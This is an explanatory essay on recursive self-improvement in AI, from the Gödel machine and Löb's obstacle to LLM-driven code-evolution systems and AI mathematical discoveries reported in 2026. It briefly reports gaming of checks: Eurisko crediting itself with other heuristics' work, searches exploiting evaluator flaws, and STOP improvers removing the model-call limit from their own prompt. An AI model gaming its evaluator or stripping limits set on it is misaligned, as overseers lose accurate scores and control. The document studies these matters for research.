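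Suppose a Gödel machine earns a point for each puzzle it solves before a deadline, and each puzzle takes it ten seconds. With 800,000 seconds left, its proof searcher tries a program that would replace one of the solver's routines. It proves from the axioms that the new routine gives the same answers, cuts the time per puzzle to five seconds, and takes 100 seconds to install. In the remaining time, the machine would earn 159,980 points if it switched now and 80,000 if it never switched. It must also prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, because it might find an even better rewrite a minute later. Once it has proved this, it runs the program, which overwrites the old routine with the new one. Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007) adds that a rewrite could destroy the proof searcher itself, if the machine had proved that this was best.

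Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the proof also covers the option of waiting. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), he claims that if no rewrite is provably useful, humans won't find one either. This can be true only of improvements that follow from the machine's axioms. AI researchers usually adopt a new training method because it did well in experiments, and nobody has a proof that it will work on the next model.

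No practical Gödel machine exists, mainly because searching for proofs would take far too long. The proof searcher can use Leonid Levin's method, which tries every possible program but halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If the shortest program that finds the necessary proof is 50 bits long, about as much information as six letters of text, and takes one second to run, the search could last 2⁵⁰ seconds, or 36 million years. Theorists still call the method asymptotically optimal, because the slowdown factor of 2⁵⁰ stays the same however large the problem is. The machine could in principle replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to prove that the switch was worthwhile. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Roman Yampolskiy, 2015) describes such searches as theoretically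 optimal but computationally infeasible.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Proof-based self-improvement has a problem that a faster computer would not solve. The value of a rewrite depends partly on the further rewrites the new version will make, and the old version can't check all of them in advance. The old version therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions reason from the same axioms, the old version has to prove that its own method of proof is reliable.

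Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out. Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. For any statement P, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can prove P itself. For example, let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it is consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown that no such system can prove its own consistency.

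Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) worked out what this means for AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent that requires proof can approve a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, but generally not one whose axioms are as strong as its own, so each generation could prove less than the last.

One partial solution is to start with extra assumptions. Call the basic axioms T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true. Let T₂ make the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but after ten generations the extra assumptions run out. Some schemes avoid this limit but face the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button at some point proves that its successor will press it, and so leaves the job to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way,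 so no agent ever presses the button.

Another approach is to settle for less than certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in the long run, learns to trust its own later judgements. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its long-run guarantees do not ensure that any particular rewrite is safe.

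Practical systems use tests instead of proofs. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes this as the consensus approach in recent programs, including some named after the Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Löb's theorem does not prevent such programs from building more capable successors, but passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a successor will behave well in situations they don't cover.

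### AERA and the small seed

Yampolskiy reports that Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues also rejected proofs of correctness as intractable, and held that a program can reprogram itself only by experiment. Their *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes their own system, AERA, which starts from a small, hand-written seed and improves with experience, within limits that its designers set.

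AERA learns by building small models of cause and effect. It can run a model forwards to predict what will happen next, or backwards to work out how to reach a goal. When something unexpected happens, it writes new models that would have predicted it, then keeps those that continue to predict well and discards the rest. It can learn while it works, without a separate training period.

In the main demonstration, an AERA agent named S1 watched two people hold a mock television interview about recycling objects such as glass bottles and cardboard boxes. It received their words, tone of voice and movements. Its seed contained the main goals of the interviewer and the interviewee, a few actions such as pointing and grabbing, and some facts about the objects, but no grammar. By observing the interview, S1 learned to use about 100 words in many kinds of sentence, to take turns, and to work out which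 object a speaker meant from a pointing gesture. It could then take part in an interview with a person.

This is far less data than a language model needs, and S1 learned its grammar by observation. But its seed specified what each person in the interview was trying to achieve, which is a large part of understanding a conversation. The task was also narrow, and S1 learned only things people already knew. AERA improved mainly by accumulating better models, while its designers wrote the part of the program that builds and tests them. AERA is a good example of learning from little data, but it doesn't show that a seed can redesign the way it learns.

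### Yampolskiy's levels and limits

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels of change. Self-modification alters a program's code without making it better, as when a computer virus disguises itself to avoid detection. Self-improvement makes a program better at its job but keeps its basic method, and the gains soon shrink, as they do for a compiler run on its own code. Yampolskiy's third level, recursive self-improvement, also requires the program to replace its method with a fundamentally better one, more than once.

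By this standard, Eurisko mostly achieved self-improvement. Its heuristics about heuristics were a step towards recursive self-improvement, but they never led to a series of successively better designs. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that no working example existed, and in July 2026 Zhang and colleagues still found no convincing one among deployed systems.

He also lists many reasons, of widely varying strength, why self-improvement might be impossible or limited. One is a short proof by contradiction. If a program can't solve a certain problem but rewrites itself into one that can, then it could solve the problem all along, because the rewriting was part of the solution. This confuses being unable to solve a problem now with being unable ever to solve it, and the same reasoning would imply that a student who can't yet do calculus could never learn it.

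The laws of physics limit how much any computer can do, but Yampolskiy thinks we are probably very far from those limits. Performance on some tasks is also limited. Computers have solved checkers, for instance, so more intelligence would not improve their play. A limit on one task matters little if the program has plenty of other problems to work on.

Matt Mahoney, whose work Yampolskiy summarises, considers a program that rewrites itself repeatedly without any outside information. The original program and the number 1,000,000, which takes only about 20 bits to write down, completely describe its millionth version, so in this sense a million rewrites add almost no information. But a short description can still produce something very useful. AlphaZero's skill at chess, for example, grew from little more than the rules. Mahoney's limit does not apply to a program that does experiments, because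 it takes in new information from the world.

A more serious difficulty for a seed AI could be understanding itself. A squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and a program might likewise be too complex for its own intelligence to understand. Improvement could make this worse if the program's complexity grows faster than its intelligence. Small errors could also build up over many generations, because a bug that does no harm at first is hard to notice.

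It is difficult to tell whether a change is an improvement, and these early programs provide more evidence for this limit than for any other. If one version is better at chess and the other at poker, the program has to decide which matters more. It also has to test successors more intelligent than itself, and nobody knows how to do that in general. Eurisko had a much simpler form of the problem when one of its heuristics earned nearly the highest possible score by crediting itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

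## How do today's self-improving and discovery programs work?

Most of today's self-improving and discovery programs edit code and keep the best results, much as AM and Eurisko did, but now a language model proposes the edits and a separate evaluator scores them. A model trained on a lot of human-written code can make sensible changes to programs far longer than the half-page definitions that AM couldn't usefully change. The evaluator is usually outside the code the program may change, so an edit can't raise its own score as directly as Eurisko's worst heuristic did.

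In each round, the harness picks some of the better programs found so far and shows them to the model with their scores. The model writes a changed version, the evaluator runs and scores it, and the harness stores the result.

### The loop by hand

Suppose the task is to pack six parcels into as few boxes as possible. The parcels arrive in order, weighing 3, 8, 4, 7, 6 and 2 kilograms, and a box holds 10 kilograms. A person writes an evaluator that runs a packing program, rejects it if any box is overweight or any parcel is missing, and otherwise counts the boxes. The person also writes a crude first program, which fills one box at a time and closes it for good when the next parcel doesn't fit. This program uses five boxes, because only the last two parcels share a box.

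The model receives the program and its score, and proposes two changes. The first raises the weight limit to 11 kilograms. This would reduce the total to three boxes, but two of them would be over the original limit, so the evaluator rejects the change. The second keeps every box open and puts each parcel in the first one with room. The parcels of 3, 4 and 2 kilograms now share a box, and the total falls to four boxes.

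In the second round, the model starts from the four-box program. It first tries packing the smallest parcels first, which still takes four boxes. Then it tries the largest first, which pairs 8 with 2, 7 with 3 and 6 with 4, and takes three. The parcels weigh 30 kilograms in total, so no later round can do better, however good the model is. For further improvement, somebody would have to supply a harder set of parcels. If the evaluator hadn't checked the weights, the loop would have settled on the overweight boxes in the first round.

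### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) ran this loop on a single Python function of up to 10 or 20 lines. It found better rules for packing items into bins and new constructions for the cap set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. It used millions of proposals from a small model, and larger models brought no benefit. Each proposal had to be testable within 20 minutes on one processor.

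*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor program from DeepMind that can change whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of proposals. The user marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies the evaluator. The prompt for each round contains a parent program, a few others as inspiration, and any equations or papers the user thinks relevant. The model replies with pieces of old code and the new code to replace them. Gemini 2.0 Flash makes many quick proposals, while the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro makes fewer but better ones.

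The system gives new programs increasingly difficult tests, so it wastes little computing power on bad ones. It also stores a variety of programs, including some with mediocre scores, because they may contain code that is useful in a later program. In experiments on matrix multiplication, results got worse when the team used only a small model or when they gave the model the same starting program every time.

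AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve started from a standard optimisation program and made 15 successive changes to it, and the improved program then found the 48-multiplication method.

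Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. A kernel that multiplies large matrices cuts them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size. This rule made an important kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers usually spent months on such work.

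Together, the two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. The model did help shorten the training of its successors, but Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said that each round of improvement takes months. Their other results for Google include a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power and a 32% speed-up of a kernel used to run models.

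### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Much of the best evidence about what AlphaEvolve needs from people comes from a later study, *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, the mathematician Terence Tao and colleagues (2025). They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. It matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several.

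In mathematical experiments, AlphaEvolve has mostly written programs that search for a mathematical object instead of constructing it directly. A call to a language model takes far more computation than checking one candidate, but a single call can produce a search program that checks millions of candidates in a couple of minutes. Each new search program starts from the best object found so far, so programs that make large jumps do well early on, and programs that make small improvements to a nearly optimal object do well later.

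Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. On one of the simpler problems, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars in model fees, though it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive model. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

Expert advice made a large difference. One problem was to find the smallest possible Nikodym sets in a finite plane of q² points. A set is Nikodym if, for every point of the plane, some line through that point has all its other points in the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The mathematicians then told it, without giving a method, that it was possible to leave out about q^(3/2), which is far more when q is large. It immediately began to find much smaller sets, and eventually left out about that many points.

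The mathematicians also had to keep the search from exploiting flaws in the evaluator. For example, if an evaluator checked that a function was positive by testing it at many separate points, the search would find functions that were negative between those points. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is very good at finding constructions that are within reach of existing mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to look for, and that it is probably the wrong tool where progress needs a deep new idea. It also works best when a slightly better object gets a slightly better score, so the search can improve gradually.

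### Programs that rewrite their own harness

AlphaEvolve can improve some of its own prompts, but its engineers wrote the rest of the loop, which stays fixed. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) applies a loop of this kind to itself. It starts with a short program, the seed improver, which asks a language model for better versions of a given program and returns the highest-scoring one. Since the improver is also a program, it can work on its own code. The seed improver, I₀, produces I₁ from its own code, I₁ produces I₂ in the same way, and so on. An improver's score is the average score of the programs it produces on a set of test tasks.

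The main test task was to predict labels for strings of ten bits. Each label depended on whether a hidden subset of the bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and some of the example labels were wrong. With GPT-4, average results rose over the first few rounds, but they fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. This result fits well with Yudkowsky's argument that an AI needs intelligence to improve its own intelligence, because the same loop helped or hurt depending on the model inside it.

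One of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, also beat the seed on five tasks it had not been optimised for. Scores rose from 21% to 75% on a standard logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem. GPT-4 had reinvented several well-known search methods for the improver, such as keeping a population of solutions and combining them. Early trials put the limit on model calls in the improver's own prompt, and later versions of the improver removed it. Zelikman and colleagues don't call their system full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed.

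The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger system of this kind. It uses tests instead of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. It starts with one coding agent, a language model in a harness that lets it carry out programming tasks. This first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads records of its own attempts at test problems, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

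The best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout. Agents learned to view files a few lines at a time and to replace a single passage instead of a whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. Human engineers had already built many such features, and the best agent roughly matched a leading open-source agent on SWE-bench.

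The improvements carried over to a newer model than the one used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of the problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%. A better harness can therefore greatly increase what a fixed model achieves.

The best evidence that this was more than ordinary tuning comes from a control experiment in which the original agent, rather than its improved successors, made all the changes. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off below those of the full system. A second control always built on the latest version, and one bad change held back every version after it. In the full system, scores along the line of agents leading to the best one dipped twice before recovering.

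Even the full system still performed worse than the best closed systems after 80 rounds and about two weeks of running, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would catch up. The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. An agent could in principle use Python to rewrite the code that trains its model, but the team left that for later because training is so expensive.

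Systems from 2026 change how the search chooses and tests agents. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well all its descendants perform, since an agent with a poor score may still have excellent descendants. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share what they learn. It reports that a SWE-bench run costs about $13,000, both for its own system and for the Darwin Gödel Machine, most of it for testing the agents. In its record of the best agent's changes, four changes added a total of 52 percentage points, including 22 from a change to how the agent handles tests. Three successive revisions of the editing tool added only 8 in total.

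*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets agents and evaluators evolve together instead of keeping the evaluator fixed. One run produces an agent that writes papers and agents that review them. This could keep the tests from becoming too easy, and it extends the method to work that has no simple automatic score. But the writers and reviewers could come to agree on standards that nobody else shares, so people still need some outside check on both.

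### Training the model on the problem itself

In all the systems described so far, the model that makes the proposals can see earlier solutions in its prompt, but it isn't trained on them. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which trains the model on the one problem it is trying to solve. The model used was gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. In each of 50 steps, the model makes 512 attempts, and reward-based training on their scores adjusts a small set of added weights.

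Ordinary training of this type maximises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts, and a larger β gives more weight to the best ones. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 5 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. But with β at 2, the formula gives 2 for the first model and 7.7 for the second, so training favours the one that occasionally does very well. In practice the method adjusts β as it goes, because a large value makes early training unstable.

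One of the test problems was Paul Erdős's minimum overlap problem from 1955. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, A and B, so that when you subtract every number in B from every number in A, the most common difference turns up as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different differences. The open question is how small the highest count can be as a fraction of n when n is very large.

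The table compares TTT-Discover with earlier results and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training.

| Problem | Better is | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
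| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | None | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest | Higher | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data | Higher | 0.64 | None | 0.62 | 0.71 |

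These results are impressive because a run costs about $500 and the model is much weaker than the best closed ones, but most of the margins are small. The improvement on Erdős's problem is 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, yet closes only about 2.5% of the gap between the best known upper and lower bounds. Simply making 25,600 attempts also beat AlphaEvolve on that problem. In the fishing-net contest, TTT-Discover started from another AI system's program, which would have come fifth, and beat the human winner by about 0.01%.

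It set no record on the second autocorrelation inequality, only matched the best known results for packing circles in a square, and didn't significantly beat the best human on a second kernel. On the cell data, an ordinary search with fixed weights reached 0.70, so training added very little. A biologist who reviewed that result warned that a better score may not lead to new biological insights.

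The kernel experiments show most clearly what training contributes. By the team's own timing, the best kernel from independent attempts ran in 5,352 microseconds. Letting the model build on earlier solutions, without training, cut this to 2,061. Training alone barely helped, at 5,274, but the two together reached 1,203. So the familiar loop of building on earlier solutions produced most of the speedup, and training made a large difference only when combined with it.

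The method needs scores that vary by degree, so it can't yet handle problems where an attempt simply succeeds or fails, as with most proofs. The training also targets a single problem and isn't designed to make the model better at the next one. It would therefore earn limited credit for adaptability by the standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. *Evolving in Thought Space* (October 2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, and leaves unchanged the much larger model that writes the solutions. This takes less compute, but the training still targets one problem at a time.

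### What people supply, and what might make gains compound

| System | What changes | What people supply | Where gains level off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for the task, and some prompts | Problem, evaluator, first program, Gemini models, computing budget, often expert hints | Where progress needs a deep new idea or has no automatic score |
| STOP | The harness | Test tasks, seed improver, GPT-4, limit on model calls | Not established after a few rounds; results fall with weaker models |
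| Darwin Gödel Machine | The harness | Coding tests, first agent, rules of the search, fixed models, budget for two weeks | Below the best closed systems after 80 rounds |
| TTT-Discover | Added weights, for one problem | Problem, evaluator, open model, about $500 | At or near existing records on some problems; needs graded scores |

In every row of the table, people supply the evaluator and the base model, and either can limit how far the program improves. Even with a perfect harness, an agent can't solve a problem that is beyond its base model's abilities. Once a program gets a perfect score, the evaluator can't be used to select a better one.

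In a July 2026 paper, separate from the one on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Jiang Zhang and colleagues propose a different explanation for why gains level off. They start from John von Neumann's observation that machines usually build things simpler than themselves. He argued that above a certain level of complexity, a machine could build others at least as complex as itself. Such a machine needs a working part and a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar threshold for self-improvement, which a system crosses when it can form, access and use a sufficiently complete description of whatever it is improving. They call this ability introspection.

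The paper's mathematical argument uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. The paper uses this result to construct a program that simulates itself and tests changes to itself, which shows that such programs can exist. It presents the claim that language models fall short of the threshold as a judgement about their design, and the construction doesn't establish that claim. There is also no scale yet for measuring how close a model is to the threshold.

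As evidence, Zhang and colleagues point out that many self-improvement loops soon stop helping. When models criticise and revise their own answers, the gains usually end after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make the reasoning worse. Models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text can lose variety and get worse. The paper treats this as a separate problem, which would affect even a system with perfect self-knowledge.

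The evidence about failed self-correction fits the introspection hypothesis, but it fits at least as well with the simpler hypothesis that models are poor judges of their own work. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving for much longer with an outside evaluator and no access to its model's weights. A model could in principle read a file of its own weights, but it couldn't tell from billions of numbers which ones to change. The paper also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement, so even a system well above the threshold would sometimes have to run experiments.

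The hypothesis may still be right about changes deeper than the harness, because a system able to identify why its model fails could choose much better experiments. Researchers could test this by giving two identical systems the same evaluator and budget, letting only one inspect its model's internals, and seeing whether its gains last longer.

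## Have AI systems made discoveries of their own?

In early 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Cole Wyeth, a researcher in AI theory, both claimed that language models had discovered nothing important. METR quotes Patel's statement from April 2025 that models had nearly every known fact in memory but "haven't, as far as I know, made a single new discovery". He found this strange, because a person who knew that much would surely notice connections that specialists miss.

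The claim was close to true at the time. Search programs that used a language model, such as FunSearch, had found new constructions, but no model had settled a question that mathematicians cared much about. The first prominent claim that one had done so was wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice president of science, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers.

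By the summer of 2026, AI systems had plainly made discoveries, at least in mathematics. People still dispute how much credit the model deserves for each one.

### The first important results

Erdős's unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. OpenAI had chosen the problem while evaluating the model. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company said the model had worked autonomously.

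The proof was 18 pages long, short enough for mathematicians to read. Jacob Tsimerman, one of those who praised it, had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. A later project translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The translation took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library.

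Quanta Magazine reports that the solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five papers that followed from the solution, including one in which Bloom and three colleagues disproved another well-known conjecture for the real numbers. This use by other researchers is a better sign of the result's importance than OpenAI's description.

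On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and said that Claude Fable 5 had found it. The conjecture is about maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture held that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, other polynomial formulas will undo the map. Alpöge chose the problem. On the prompting, thezvi quotes a remark that it all began with "one guy bullying his Claude during the World Cup final" (*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

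Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample like this by multiplying out the determinant and confirming that two different points map to the same point. It is less clear what resources it took to find. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

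OpenAI did give a cost for its next ten results, which it published on 1 August. It said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. They came from an internal version of Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the problems, people wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. The announcement doesn't include the number of problems Astra failed to solve, so the $2,000 covers only the ten successes, and the whole search may have cost far more.

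The best known of the ten is the non-sofic group. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can follow one another, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if shuffles of finite sets can approximate it as closely as you like. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra constructed one that isn't.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the result had stunned him until he studied it as he would a human's paper (*OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). The key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University was angrier, saying that Astra's new limit on how densely balls can pack in high dimensions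 depended on an argument that he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI had presented it as new. OpenAI first claimed that none of the ten problems had seen progress on the main result for a decade, but later changed the wording.

These complaints are mostly about credit, but they also bear on originality. If the ingredients were already in the literature, the model's contribution was connecting them. That is a real contribution, and many good human papers do only that. It is also the kind of discovery Patel said the models should have been making.

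Other models soon obtained some of the same results. According to thezvi's collection of reactions, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved that non-sofic groups exist in their ordinary chat interfaces. Alpöge said that Fable reproduced about half of the ten results within a day from a generic prompt without internet access, though eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that nobody had yet made a like-for-like public comparison. The later attempts had a large advantage because the people running them knew these problems could be solved.

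### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, contains a proof that such a flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth force stirs a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards, with a core that shrinks as it spins faster.

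The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes how this came about. On 1 September, after rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, OpenAI set a new model to work on all six open ones. The model had been in training for only a few days, and OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had not expected it to solve any. The effort grew from about 100 agents, or running copies of the model, to as many as 10,000. Over 88 hours they exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the pieces of text a model writes. The computing cost millions of dollars, at least a thousand times OpenAI's figure for the ten August results combined.

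Tristan Buckmaster of New York University objected that he and Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's Codex as well as Claude. He said OpenAI began only after it received information about their work. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions, which contained their drafts, but got no answer. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Unless OpenAI can trace whether that happened, nobody can tell how much of the proof's approach was original to the model.

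Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the problem as solved. However, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, a computer has checked the proof in the code, but people are struggling to read the one in the paper.

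### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each family answers one problem, the model produced results OpenAI thought worth publishing on about 9% of the problems.

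Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The exceptions include work on the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. A single prompt would leave very little room for human guidance during the work, but outsiders can't confirm that only one was used. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, had urged AI companies to publish their prompts and computing costs. OpenAI gave an average cost but withheld the prompts and the costs for individual problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until people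 can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

His caution is reasonable, because a prompt can contain a lot of help. OpenAI did publish the prompt it used for another of its proofs, and Sutherland told Scientific American that most of it was there to make the model put in enough effort. Giving that kind of help requires no mathematical insight into the problem.

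The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well fast algorithms can approximate hard problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported at the time of the release that mathematicians had not confirmed these results and that the advisory group had not endorsed the findings. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI accepts that some of those without one may contain errors.

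### Proofs that nobody fully understands

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about how the prime numbers thin out. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and if the hypothesis is true, the real count strays from the estimate as little as possible. Anthropic's first result in this area came from an employee asking Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that the model was an unreleased research version. Its result did not settle the hypothesis.

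On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet expert in those parts and that his own summary of them might make no sense. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, said he was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

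That confidence depends largely on Lean, which confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody still has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The same article says that nobody outside the team had reported doing so, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified the proof. On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed even with no outside force. The claim depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released.

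OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists was further along by then. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and proving that it is mathematically sound is half of another Millennium problem. On 10 November, a committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI said it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked whether about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof written in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not published.

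The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers, began in the 1980s. Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He called the proof a very important milestone, but he knows of no comparable groundwork for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution to it is a long way off. His view also fits the non-sofic group, since the models have done best where people had already found a promising approach but lacked the time or patience to finish the work.

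### A test with a fixed budget

The mathematician Terence Tao has said that evidence of this kind mostly comes from uncontrolled conditions. Companies announce their successes but not their failures, the costs are often unknown, human experts may have guided the work, and part of a solution may already be in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, add that nobody runs different models on the same problems. Their test addresses most of these complaints and is the most direct test so far of whether a model can make discoveries with limited resources.

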